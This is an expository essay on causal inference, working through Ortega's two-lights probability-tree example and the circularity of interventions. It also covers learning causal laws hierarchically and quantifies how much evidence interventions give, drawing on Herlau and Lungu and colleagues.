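Ortega chose trees because a graph with fixed arrows cannot represent doubt about their direction. Ortega's 2011 paper includes a diagram in which the value of one variable determines which way an arrow points, and says that this variable "operates on a meta-level" of the graph. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega adds that equations don't help, because the hypothesis would then determine which equations belong in the model, and one can't calculate anything until all the equations are in place.

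Bayesians who work with graphs can easily reply by leaving each graph as it is and giving it a probability. Heckerman, and Castelletti and Consonni, do this. Huber mentions a version in decision theory by the philosopher Reuben Stern, who assigns degrees of certainty to pairs of a graph and a probability distribution. If we give green → red and red → green a probability of 1/2 each and update on do(green on) and a lit red bulb, the arithmetic is the same as on the tree, and the answer is 3/5. The hypothesis stays outside both graphs, but the calculation doesn't require it to be inside one.

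Ortega expected this reply. On the web page for his 2011 talk, he writes that his method may sound like placing priors over causal graphs, but he denies that it is, because causal hypotheses can include "hyper-causes" that graphs cannot express. He adds that few people seem to understand this point or care about it.

In a hybrid car, for example, the electric motor turns the wheels when the driver accelerates, and the wheels turn the motor to charge the battery when the driver brakes. The position of the pedals therefore determines the causal direction. The pedals are also an ordinary part of the system, since the driver can observe and set them, and they have causes of their own, such as a traffic light. A prior over two graphs suits an unknown direction that stays the same from trial to trial, whereas here the direction changes every few minutes for a known reason. We could use a different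 graph for each pedal position, but the pedals would then belong to neither graph. In a tree, the branching for the pedals comes before the branchings for the motor and the wheels. The DeepMind group's variable X plays the same role as the pedals.

Ortega is right that a tree can express causal orders that vary with context, which a single causal graph cannot do. But this is no reason to prefer a tree in the two-lights example, because Ortega stipulates that one hypothesis holds throughout.

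A single graph can reproduce the numbers for the lights if we don't read its arrows as causes. In this graph, the hypothesis, the switch and the green light all have arrows into the red light, and the probability table for red includes an entry of 3/4 for "green causes red, set on" and 1/2 for "red causes green, set on". The graph calculates the probabilities correctly and gives 3/5. But it has an arrow from green to red even when red causes green, so the causal claims are represented in the probability table rather than by the arrows.

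Trees also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues say that their algorithms don't use independence between variables, although doing so could greatly reduce computation. They left for future work any counterpart to Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out when data collected without intervening are enough to calculate the effect of an intervention.

### An agent that mistakes its own choice for evidence

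The difference between seeing and doing matters most to someone who acts on a model built from other people's actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, and an agent builds a probability model from records of the expert's choices.

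As a spectator, the agent does well. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for each box, sees the expert choose box 1, and concludes that the prize is there:

P(prize in box 1 | expert chooses box 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

Now the agent has to choose for itself, without being told where the prize is. In its model, the expert picks each box with probability 1/2, so the agent picks at random and gets box 1. If it treats this choice as one more observation, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been equally certain that the prize was there. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it leaves out the factors 1 and 0, which describe how the expert's choice depends on the prize. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 1/2 until the agent opens the box.

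The paper also includes a longer game with five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.25. The modelled expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Six imitators of this expert each played twenty rounds. Three conditioned on their own past choices as observations, and two of these settled on a wrong machine. The other three treated their past choices as interventions, and all of them were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

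Three runs of each kind only illustrate the result, but the probabilities explain it. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss alone should divide the odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best by 3, since losing has probability 0.25 on the best machine and 0.75 on the others. But an imitator that conditions on its own choice also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because an expert who plays machine 3 probably has a good reason. The odds therefore double after a loss. After a win, they are multiplied by 18, when they should only triple.

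Ortega and colleagues think the same mistake can affect language models, which generate text by predicting each word from the words before it. A model that treats its own earlier words as if an informed person had written them can take its guess as evidence that the guess is correct.

The agent with the boxes went wrong by using the wrong likelihood, not because Bayes' rule failed. The factors 1 and 0 describe a chooser who knows where the prize is, but the agent would have picked box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize was. With that likelihood, ordinary conditioning gives 1/2. The paper points out that engineers who design controllers avoid the problem in a similar way, by treating an action as an index that selects a distribution and not as a random event. Dawid treats the switch the same way.

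We could also add a variable for whether the chooser knows where the prize is. Suppose a spectator sees a stranger choose box 1 and thinks the stranger is equally likely to be the expert or someone guessing. If the prize is in box 1, the probability of that choice is the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4. If the prize is in box 2, it is the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4. So the spectator should assign probability 3/4 to the prize being in box 1.

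Ortega considered a variable of this kind for a similar game with urns, but found it unsatisfactory because an agent might not know its value. The agent would then need another variable for whether it knows that value, and so on without end. The stranger's case suggests that this regress is not very serious, because the spectator didn't know whether the stranger knew, and dealt with it by averaging. An agent making its own choice is usually in an easier position, since it knows whether anyone has told it where the prize is.

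The example depends on the prize being in place before anyone chooses. Ortega and colleagues also consider the opposite order, where the probabilities are the same but the choice comes first and determines where the prize is. For instance, a host could wait for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box. An agent that picks box 1 at random should then be certain of finding the prize there, even though it treats its choice as an intervention. Records of the expert's choices look the same in both versions, so the agent has to know the causal order before it can work out what its own action implies.

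### What an experimenter has to believe about the switch

If people need causal knowledge to interpret an intervention, and interventions are how they get causal knowledge, then the method seems circular. Cartwright accepts the first premise in her slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Whether the circularity makes the method useless depends on which causal claims people must assume beforehand.

Woodward's conditions for an intervention give a list. For turning the switch to count as an intervention on the green light, for the purpose of finding out whether green affects red, four things must be true:

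1. The switch affects the green light.
2. When the switch is at "on" or "off", nothing else affects the green light.
3. If the switch affects the red light at all, it does so only through the green light.
4. The position of the switch is statistically independent of anything that affects the red light by a route that bypasses green.

Every item on this list is or contains a causal claim. None of them refers to a person, so the experimenter's feeling of having freely turned the switch does not show whether they hold.

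This circularity is an obstacle for a philosopher who wants to define causation. *Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis* classes both Cartwright's and Woodward's accounts as non-reductive because they use causal notions to explain what causation is. Strandin, in *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, reports that many critics have considered the circularity fatal, and that Woodward replied by giving up any claim to a reductive definition and stressing the theory's usefulness for causal reasoning. Strandin accepts that the theory is useful but thinks its standard formulation invites misunderstanding because it looks just like a definition.

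An experimenter with a box of lights doesn't need a definition. None of the four conditions includes the claim that green affects red, or that red affects green, so the experimenter can believe all four while giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and then learn something about the lights. They use beliefs about one set of causal relations to reach a conclusion about another.

The experimenter still needs a reason to trust the switch, just as the cook needs a reason to trust the thermometer. If the only way to get one is to intervene again, that second intervention also needs to be justified. In practice, people stop asking for justification when they reach something that nobody in the dispute doubts, such as a wiring diagram or a coin toss, but they could be wrong about it.

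### Which acts count as interventions

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show how an experiment can become circular without anyone noticing. They imagine a conversation between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and has ruled out a common cause. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution.

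After Omar's first attempt, B varies more widely than before, so Sofia asks him to try again. On his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Omar wonders whether this refutes Sofia's claim. She says that he intervened on A as well, and that he must change B without changing A's distribution. On his third attempt, B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

The experimenter's prediction that A would keep its usual distribution was bound to succeed, because she had decided to count an act as an intervention on B only if A kept that distribution. If B had caused A, she could have rejected every attempt that showed this.

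This problem is provably general. On what is called the natural reading of an intervention, an act counts as an intervention on certain variables if it gives them the intended distribution, leaves every other variable responding to its causes as before, and creates no new dependencies. On this reading, any causal hypothesis that fits the undisturbed data will also pass every experimental test, because an act that contradicts its predictions does not count as the intervention in question.

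With the lights, suppose someone committed to "red causes green" forces green on 100 times and finds red on 75 times, when their hypothesis implied about 50. On the natural reading, they can answer that red has departed from its usual rate, so the switch must have acted on the red light too, and the trials were never interventions on green alone. Someone committed to "green causes red" who found red on 50 times could say that the switch must have interfered with red's response to green. The likelihood ratio calculated earlier would then never apply to a result that either of them disliked.

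Avoiding this has a price. The authors list four principles that each sound reasonable:

- An act that produces the same distribution as an intervention is that intervention.
- One act doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an act counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- Interventions don't create new dependencies between variables.

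They prove that anyone who accepts all four is back with the circular reading.

One solution is to count every act that puts the green light in the required state as an intervention on green, whatever happens to red. This abandons the second principle, since an act that sets both lights now counts as an intervention on green and also as one on the pair. Experiments can then refute hypotheses, including true ones. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which every available act disturbs two variables in a way that lets the reverse of the original causal direction pass all the tests. A switch that leaked current into the red bulb could produce the same result with the lights.

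Another way is to count only the simplest act that makes the intended change. For example, a study might pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and measure their heart health before and after. If the participants also take up hard exercise to compensate, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking. We can exclude them without looking at their heart data, on the grounds that smoking and exercising is a more complicated change than smoking alone. But this requires a measure of how complicated an act is, and in at least one example, two plausible measures lead to opposite verdicts on the same causal model.

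These results apply to rules for deciding what counts as an intervention, and the circular rule uses only the distributions of the variables in the model. An experimenter often knows more, such as who built the switch and where its wires go. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that intuition is sometimes good enough for useful causal modelling. They doubt that it is enough when the variables are summaries that a computer has extracted from data such as the pixels of an image, because nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean to set only that variable.

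The experimenter with the box of lights can avoid a vicious circle by deciding whether the switch acted on green alone before seeing what red does, and on grounds that don't depend on how the two lights are related. Someone who suspects a leak could take the green bulb out of its socket and turn the switch to "on" many times. If red comes on more often than usual with no green light to affect it, the switch has another route to red, and both sides should discount the earlier trials. If red keeps to its usual rate, a defender of "red causes green" loses the most obvious way to explain away the 75 trials. This test makes the causal assumption that removing the bulb blocks the route through green and changes nothing else, but a person can accept that without taking a side on which light causes the other.

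## What the lights can teach about the spinners

Ortega also describes a second device, connected to the box of lights by a cable, with a green spinner and a red spinner that can each lock in a horizontal or a vertical position. A hidden mechanism picks the positions at random, and the state of the lights has no effect on them. Even if nobody has touched or looked at the spinners, forcing the green light on and seeing the red light come on can be evidence that the green spinner drives the red one.

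This works because Ortega assumes that both devices follow the same colour law. Either green drives red on both, or red drives green on both. He thinks the cable and the matching colours suggest some such relation between the two mechanisms, and he deliberately excludes the two mixed cases, where the devices run in opposite directions. The devices share only this causal direction, so someone who already knew it could learn nothing about the spinners' positions from the lights.

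### Adding the spinners to the tree

Ortega attaches a small tree for the spinners to each of the eight endpoints of the tree for the lights. The green spinner's branching comes first on the "green causes red" side, and the red spinner's comes first on the "red causes green" side. Each small tree has four endpoints, so the full tree has 32. Ortega gives no probabilities for the new branches, so we will assume they are the same as for the lights: the first spinner is vertical with probability 1/2, and the second matches it with probability 3/4.

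The earlier posterior of 3/5 for "green causes red" came from joint probabilities of 3/8 and 1/4 for the two hypotheses. On the larger tree, the spinners divide the 3/8 into 9/64, 3/64, 3/64 and 9/64. Nobody has looked at the spinners, so all four parts remain possible, and they still add up to 3/8. The 1/4 also divides into parts that add up to 1/4. The posterior is therefore still 3/5, whatever probabilities we give the new branches.

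But "green causes red" is now a claim about both devices, so 3/5 is also the probability that the green spinner drives the red one. This changes what the learner should expect if someone locks the green spinner in the vertical position. Before the trial with the lights, the learner would have given a vertical red spinner a probability of 5/8, or 0.625. Now the probability is 3/5 × 3/4 + 2/5 × 1/2, or 0.65. The trial doesn't change the learner's predictions about undisturbed spinners, since both hypotheses predict the same frequencies for them.

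### When the devices may run in opposite directions

Now put the mixed cases back and give all four combinations a prior of 1/4:

| Lights | Spinners | Prior | Probability of red light on after do(green on) | Posterior if red is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green causes red | Green causes red | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/10 |
| Green causes red | Red causes green | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/10 |
| Red causes green | Green causes red | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
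| Red causes green | Red causes green | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

The first two rows add up to 3/5, so the learner has found out as much about the lights as before. The first and third rows, where the green spinner drives the red one, add up to 1/2, so the learner has found out nothing about the spinners.

Ortega concludes that nobody could extrapolate to the spinners while keeping all four hypotheses. That is true if the four are equally likely, but a learner can keep all four and still extrapolate if the priors favour the matching pairs. Let c be the probability that the devices share a direction. Each matching pair then has a prior of c/2 and each mixed pair has (1 − c)/2. After the same trial, the probability that the green spinner drives the red one is

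3c/5 + 2(1 − c)/5

The first term covers the case where the spinners run the same way as the lights, and the second covers the case where they run the opposite way. The sum is Ortega's 3/5 at c = 1, 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 at c = 0.8, and 1/2 at c = 1/2. If c is below 1/2, the trial counts against the green spinner. Someone who knows that the manufacturer always wires the second device in reverse has c = 0 and should lower the probability to 2/5.

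The value of c also limits how much anyone can learn about the spinners from the lights. As a learner repeats the trial until there is no real doubt that the green light drives the red one, the probability that the green spinner drives the red one approaches c. If c is 0.8, that probability never passes 0.8, and the learner has to intervene on the spinners to become more certain.

A learner who sets c to 1 avoids this limit but can become almost certain of something false about the spinners. Suppose the green light does drive the red one, but the red spinner drives the green one. In 100 trials with the green light forced on, the red light comes on 75 times, and the odds in favour of "green causes red" rise to about 480,000 to 1, for the spinners as well as the lights. It would typically take about 90 trials with the green spinner to bring those odds back to even, and these trials would also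 undo the learner's correct belief about the lights. A learner with c = 0.8 would start on the spinners with odds of only 4 to 1 against the truth, and about ten trials would typically bring them to even.

### What the experiment adds and what the link adds

Learning about the spinners from the lights requires both an intervention on the lights and a link between the devices. Observing the undisturbed lights gives no evidence between the hypotheses, so the probability of the spinner hypothesis stays at 1/2 even if c is 1. If someone forces the green light on but c is 1/2, the result is evidence about the lights but not about the spinners.

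The learner can't get the link from the trial either. The probability that the devices share a direction is still c whether the red light comes on or stays off, because each result is, on average, as likely with a matching pair as with a mixed pair. So c has to come from somewhere else. Ortega writes that we could be said to be "imprinting our own causal laws onto our experience". He ends by asking, without trying to answer, where these constraints come from and what logic they obey.

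### Rules about kinds of variables

In medicine, people have long written such links into their models by hand. Mansinghka, Kemp and colleagues (2012), in *Structured Priors for Structure Learning*, give the example of QMR-DT, a diagnostic network that allows arrows from diseases to symptoms but not the reverse. They imagine an expert system that knows about lung conditions and then receives data about liver conditions. All the variables are new, so the system can't reuse any particular arrow, but it can reuse the pattern that diseases cause symptoms.

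*Typing assumptions improve identification in causal discovery* (Brouillard, Taslakian and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this kind of rule as an assumption called type consistency. If any variable of one type directly causes a variable of another type, then no variable of the second type directly causes one of the first. With colours as the types, this is Ortega's colour law. The paper's theorems are about variables within one system. The paper leaves for future work carrying causal directions across separate systems that share types, as Ortega does with the spinners.

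Within one system, the rule can sometimes make an intervention unnecessary. For example, a box might have two green bulbs, both linked to one red bulb but not directly to each other. Under the rule, either both green bulbs drive the red one or the red one drives both. In the first case the green bulbs go on and off independently, and in the second they are correlated, so an observer can find the direction just by watching. Without the rule, a correlation between the green bulbs could also mean that one of them drives the red bulb, which drives the other. Ortega's devices have only two variables each, so this method doesn't work on them.

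A strict rule fails in medicine because there are many exceptions. For example, an itch is a symptom, but scratching it can cause an infection. *Tags for DAGs* (2025) relaxes the rule by giving each variable several tags instead of a single type, and by measuring how much information a pair of tags gives about an arrow's direction. The tags can be noisy, so one arrow's direction is only partial evidence about another's, as with the two devices when c is between 1/2 and 1.

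### Learning the link from earlier devices

A learner could also estimate c from experience. Suppose the learner has experimented on eight pairs of cabled devices and found that seven shared a direction. If the learner began with a uniform prior over c, its expected value is now (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. On a ninth pair, one trial with the lights would therefore raise the probability of the spinner hypothesis to 0.56. For a learner with no such experience, the expected value of c would be 1/2, and the learner couldn't extrapolate from the lights to the spinners.

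This is a small hierarchical Bayesian model. In such models, as *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains, the priors depend on higher-level variables that the learner also estimates from data. Here c is the higher-level variable, and the eight earlier pairs are the data. *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives a more general account of this kind. On this account, an abstract theory specifies which kinds of things can affect which others, and it generates the hypotheses about any particular system along with their priors. People learn the theory by applying Bayes' rule one level up. The paper left most of the work of developing and testing this to future research.

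In *Learning to Learn Causal Models*, Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) tested whether people learn in this way. Twenty-four people used an on-screen machine that sometimes flashed when they put a block inside and pressed a button. All the blocks in a condition looked the same. After trying several blocks, participants saw a new block make the machine flash once, then rated how often that block would make it flash in 100 more presses.

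People's answers depended on the earlier blocks. If some earlier blocks had never worked and others had worked about half the time, people thought the new block would most likely work about half the time. If every earlier block had worked only about one time in ten, they expected the same of the new one, even though it had just succeeded on its only trial. The hierarchical model predicted both results. It did worse in a condition where some blocks worked about 10% of the time and others about 90%. The model predicted that people would expect a new block to be one kind or the other before trying it, but their ratings didn't show that they had noticed two kinds.

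In a second experiment, 16 people watched a new block work on six presses out of seven. They raised their estimates faster if the earlier blocks had never worked than if those blocks had worked occasionally, even though the machine had flashed more often in the second case. If no earlier block has worked, a single flash is a strong sign that the new block is of a different kind. People were willing to drop the link between old and new blocks, which a learner with c = 1 could never do.

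These experiments tested whether people carry over what they know about how strongly a cause acts. They didn't test direction, because it was clear that the machine's flashing hadn't caused someone to press the button. Kemp and colleagues say that their model takes as given which events are causes and which are effects, although they suggest that a learner could work this out from interventions and the order of events. Tenenbaum and Niyogi (2003), in *Learning Causal Laws*, studied a case closer to Ortega's. According to Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people in that study saw simulated blocks that could light one another up, and spontaneously sorted them into types by their causal properties.

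### How far down the learning can go

The learner with eight earlier pairs already knew how to use a switch. In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) asked whether an ideal Bayesian learner could acquire that knowledge from data too. They wrote down eleven possible laws about which variables can affect which. Two of these together describe interventions as a special kind of variable that nothing in the system affects and that directly affects at most one other variable. An experimenter has to believe something similar about the switch on the box of lights. Some of the other laws were unhelpful or false, such as one stating that every variable directly affects or is affected by every other.

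Combining up to five laws gave 691 theories. The simulated learner saw data from 50 systems of four variables each, with 543 possible causal structures per system, and had to infer the theory and the structures together. In most of the 100 runs, it found the correct theory with fewer than 30 samples per system, often before it had worked out the individual systems. By about 60 samples per system, it identified structures as well as a learner given the correct theory from the start.

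Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". The theory applies to every system, so the learner can pool evidence about it from all 50, but evidence about any one system's structure comes mostly from that system. Spreading the same number of samples over more systems helped. Learning was very slow with five systems, but with 500 it caught up with the other conditions after three samples per system.

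The learner still started with a language for stating the laws, and it assumed that causes have a direction and never run in a circle. It also had a cue that marked which variables were interventions, comparable to a person's feeling of having done something. Learning was not much slower when the cue missed half of the interventions, but it was extremely slow with no cue at all. These results concern an ideal learner whose data came from the correct theory, so they show that such learning is possible, but not whether children learn this way.

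If every prior comes from a higher level, then the highest level needs a prior too. Griffiths and Tenenbaum give three reasons not to worry about this: the same rule of inference works at every level, the higher levels may have fewer hypotheses and a wider range of data, and the series stops at some basic assumptions about the nature of causality. The first two reasons make it plausible that people could learn a colour law from experience. The third implies that some constraints don't come from learning, so it answers only part of Ortega's question.

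A learner also has to decide which earlier cases are relevant. Suppose that only two of the eight earlier pairs came from the same manufacturer as the new one, and that one of those two shared a direction and the other didn't. Counting all eight pairs gives c = 0.8, but counting only those two gives c = (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/2, so the learner can infer nothing about the spinners from the lights. The model that Kemp and colleagues tested can learn how to group objects as well as how each group behaves, but it needs a prior over groupings, and theirs favours few groups.

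## How strong the evidence from an intervention is

One forced trial on Ortega's box raised the probability that green causes red from 1/2 to 3/5. The size of that increase depends on how reliably the lights match. The table below varies only the matching rate. In every row, each light is on half the time when nobody touches the box, both hypotheses start at 1/2, and somebody forces green on.

| Probability that the lights match | P(green causes red) if red comes on | P(green causes red) if red stays off |
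|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.444 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 |

Seeing red come on can raise the probability of "green causes red" from 1/2 to at most 2/3, even if the lights always match. If red causes green, red comes on half the time whatever anyone does to green, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2. No such limit applies when red stays off. At a matching rate of 0.9, red staying off favours "red causes green" by a factor of 5, and at a rate of 1 it rules out "green causes red".

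The zero in the last row is correct only if the lights never fail to match. If they fail once in a hundred times, red staying off has probability 0.01 if green causes red and 0.5 if red causes green, so the posterior that green causes red is about 0.02. Later trials can raise a posterior of 0.02 but not one of 0.

The limit is 2 because red is on so often. If the two lights came on in only one reading out of a hundred, and always together, then forcing green on and seeing red would favour "green causes red" by a factor of 100, because red would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being on if green had no influence on it. A single trial can be nearly conclusive if it produces something that rarely happens without the intervention.

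### Repeating the trial

If the trials are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. With a matching rate of 3/4, each trial where red comes on multiplies the odds for "green causes red" by 3/2, and each trial where it stays off halves them. If red comes on k times in n trials, the odds are

(3/2)^k × (1/2)^(n − k)

| Times red comes on in 20 forced trials | Odds for "green causes red" |
|---|---|
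| 10 | about 18 to 1 against |
| 12 | about 2 to 1 against |
| 13 | about 1.5 to 1 in favour |
| 15 | about 13.7 to 1 in favour |
| 17 | about 123 to 1 in favour |

Changing one trial's result from "off" to "on" triples the odds that green causes red, and the evidence favours that hypothesis when red comes on in more than about 63% of trials. In 20 trials, red comes on 15 times on average if green causes red and 10 times if red causes green, so the odds in favour of the true hypothesis are typically between 10 and 20 to 1.

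The results can favor the wrong hypothesis. If green causes red, this happens when red comes on 12 times or fewer, which has a 10% chance. If red causes green, it happens when red comes on 13 times or more, which has a 13% chance. After 100 trials, the chance of a misleading result is below 1% in either case.

Strong misleading evidence is rarer still, and its probability has a simple limit. If red causes green, each trial multiplies the odds for the false hypothesis by 3/2 or 1/2 with equal probability, so on average it multiplies them by 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and keeps an average of 1 has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. So an experimenter who wants to show, falsely, that green causes red and keeps running trials until the odds reach 20 to 1 will succeed at most one time in 20.

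These calculations require independent trials. Suppose the hidden mechanism sets the red light only once an hour, and an experimenter forces green on for the whole hour and records 20 readings. If red is on in all of them, multiplying the odds from each reading gives about 3,300 to 1. But the mechanism set the light only once, so the correct odds are 3 to 2.

### Evidence in bits

Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians often measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit in favour of a hypothesis doubles its odds. On Ortega's box, red coming on gives log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits for "green causes red", and red staying off gives 1 bit against it. In the 20 trials, red came on 15 times and stayed off 5 times, so the total is 15 × 0.585 − 5 = 3.77 bits, which is 13.7 to 1 again.

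The learner can also calculate how many bits of evidence to expect from a trial before running it. If green causes red, the average evidence for that hypothesis is 3/4 × 0.585 − 1/4 × 1 = 0.189 bits. If red causes green, the average evidence for that hypothesis is 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 0.585 = 0.208 bits. The learner gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, so the expected evidence for the true one is the average of these, 0.198 bits. At that rate, it takes about five trials to double the odds in favour of the truth.

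Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, derived this quantity for any two variables with a finite number of values. For the lights, his formula is

1/2 × the sum, over red on and red off, of [P(red | green on) − P(red)] × log₂[P(red | green on) / P(red)]

Here "red" stands for whichever state of the red light the term is about. With Ortega's numbers, it gives

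1/2 × [1/4 × 0.585 + (−1/4) × (−1)] = 1/2 × 0.396 = 0.198

The sum without the 1/2 in front is the Jeffrey divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical, as they are when the lights are independent, and swapping them doesn't change it. The 1/2 comes from the equal priors. Herlau includes it in his equation 6, for the average gain a learner actually makes, but omits it in equation 7, for the gain the learner expects beforehand. A trial with the lights would be worth 0.396 bits by equation 7 as written. This slip doubles the value of every intervention, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

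The expected evidence falls quickly as the link between the lights weakens:

| Probability that the lights match | Expected evidence per trial | Trials to reach 100 to 1, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.029 bits | 230 |
| 0.75 | 0.198 bits | 34 |
| 0.9 | 0.634 bits | 10 |

Going from 0.75 to 0.6 reduces the lights' departure from independence by a factor of 2.5, from 0.25 to 0.1, but reduces the expected evidence by a factor of almost 7. For weak links, the evidence is roughly proportional to the square of the departure, because a weaker link makes the two predictions differ less and also makes each difference count for less. An experimenter looking for an influence half as strong therefore needs about four times as many trials.

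### When the learner has to estimate the probabilities

Ortega tells the learner how often the lights match. Herlau's learner must estimate this from undisturbed readings, using a prior chosen so that those readings never favour either direction. In most of his simulations, the learner starts as if it had already seen each combination of values twice, so it treats a link as weaker than the readings suggest until it has many readings.

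His formulas show how much the caution reduces the average gain from an intervention. Suppose the undisturbed lights match in exactly three quarters of the readings. The average gain from one intervention is then 0.135 bits after 20 of these readings and 0.189 bits after 200, compared with 0.198 bits for someone who knows the true probabilities. So a learner can gain more from an intervention after taking more undisturbed readings.

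The effect is larger if the lights always match. One intervention then gives about 1.2 bits of evidence on average after 100 undisturbed readings and 2.0 bits after 1,000, and this average keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of readings. After a longer unbroken run of matches, a single mismatch is stronger evidence that green doesn't control red.

This sensitivity to rare events is also a danger. Herlau warns that a learner who underestimates the probability of a rare event can become far too confident when it happens. The cautious prior protects against this, but with few readings it can also change which intervention looks best.

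### Choosing what to force

The choice of intervention doesn't matter with Ortega's lights, because forcing either light on or off has the same expected value, but it does matter for variables with more values. In one of Herlau's examples, two variables have four possible values each, and one combination is much more common than the other 15. This is like having two dials that are both at position 1 in 90% of readings, with the other combinations equally likely.

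Forcing the first dial to position 1 gives almost no evidence about whether it controls the second. The second dial is at position 1 in 92% of all undisturbed readings and in 98% of those where the first dial is also at position 1, so both hypotheses predict nearly the same result, and the expected evidence is 0.06 bits. With the first dial forced to position 2, the second dial should be at position 1 only 25% of the time if the first controls it, but 92% of the time if it doesn't. The expected evidence is then 1.7 bits, about 30 times as much. In the simulations, a learner with only 20 undisturbed readings could identify a good intervention in this example.

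Such a large advantage is unusual. Herlau also generated 100,000 random joint distributions for two variables with eight values each. On average, choosing the intervention with the highest expected gain gave about twice as much evidence for the true direction as choosing at random.

The companion paper, *Active learning of causal probability trees*, tried the same rule on 108 data sets of real causes and effects, such as might come from weather stations or medical records, with each variable divided into five ranges. The interventions were still simulated ones. With 50 undisturbed readings to start from, the learner needed about 19 chosen interventions to become 95% certain of the correct direction, against about 31 random ones. With 200 readings, the figures were 15 and 26. These averages are somewhat too low, since a run that hadn't reached 95% after 40 interventions counted as 40. An older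 rule, which picks the intervention expected to leave the least uncertainty about the arrows, did little better than chance in this comparison. (Whether people choose their interventions well is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in experiments.)

### How fast the error shrinks

Simulations give averages for particular cases. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens to the posterior as data accumulate for two variables with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, where the effect is a multiple of the cause plus random noise. To apply this to the box, we can replace the switches with dimmers and let the variables be the brightness of each light, measured from its average. The learner doesn't know the multiple or the amounts of noise, and starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of three hypotheses: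 green causes red, red causes green, or there is no link.

If the lights are linked and the learner only observes them, the probability of "no link" goes to 0 as observations accumulate. The probabilities of the two directions settle at constants that add up to 1 and depend on the priors over the unknown quantities. With priors that treat the two directions alike, both settle at 1/2. With other priors, they settle elsewhere, and in one of the simulations the learner ended up favouring the wrong direction. The same problem produced the spurious factor of 4/3 with two readings of the lights, and more data don't remove it. The learner can't use the preference for one direction as a clue either, because whether it favours the true direction depends on the true values of quantities the learner doesn't know.

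Interventions change this completely. Suppose a fixed share of the readings are ones where somebody has forced green to a particular brightness. If the lights are linked, the probability that the learner still gives to the wrong hypotheses shrinks roughly as

e^(−N × D)

where N is the total number of readings, forced and undisturbed, and D is a constant that depends on the share of each kind. Lungu and colleagues calculated D for an example where the forced variable is the cause:

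| Share of undisturbed readings | D | Reduction in error per extra reading | D per forced reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 26% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 7% | 0.70 |

N is the total number of readings, so every undisturbed reading in the second column replaces a forced one. The column therefore doesn't show that undisturbed readings do harm. The last column, which is D divided by the share of forced readings, rises as the undisturbed readings increase. An experimenter who has money for only 50 forced readings but can observe for free should therefore observe as much as possible. If both kinds of reading cost the same, it is better in this example to mostly intervene.

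Even at equal prices, some undisturbed readings can be worth having when the forced variable is the cause. With forced readings only, D is

1/2 × ln(1 + w²y²/τ²)

where w is the change in red for each unit of green, y is how far from its average somebody forces green, and τ² is the variance of red's noise. If w and τ are both 1, forcing green 1 unit from its average gives a D of 0.35, and forcing it 3 units away gives 1.15. A timid intervention moves red so little that the change is hard to tell from noise.

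But a timid intervention also has another effect. If green causes red, holding green steady removes the part of red's variation that came from green, so red becomes less variable than usual. A learner can notice this only after learning from undisturbed readings how much red usually varies. Lungu and colleagues proved that replacing some of the forced readings with undisturbed ones speeds up learning exactly when

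w²(σ² − y²) / (w²y² + τ²) > ln(1 + w²σ²/τ²)

where σ² is green's usual variance. This can't hold if somebody forces green more than one standard deviation from its average, because the left side is then negative. It also fails if the influence is very weak or very strong. For instance, if σ and τ are both 1 and y is 0.4, the condition holds when w is 2 but not when it is 0.5 or 20.

### When the forced variable is the effect

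If instead red causes green and the experimenter forces green, red behaves as usual whatever green's brightness. That counts against "green causes red", but the same thing would happen if the lights weren't linked. With forced readings alone, however many there are, the learner can't tell reverse causation from no causation. Undisturbed readings show that the lights are linked, and forced ones show that green isn't the cause, so the learner needs both. Lungu and colleagues found that in this case D is 0 when the readings are all forced or all undisturbed, and is always largest at some mixture of the two.

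Ortega's learner avoids the problem because both of its hypotheses link the lights. If we added a "no link" hypothesis, under which each light is still on half the time, then 20 forced trials with red on 10 times would still give odds of 18 to 1 against "green causes red", but would not change the odds between "red causes green" and "no link".

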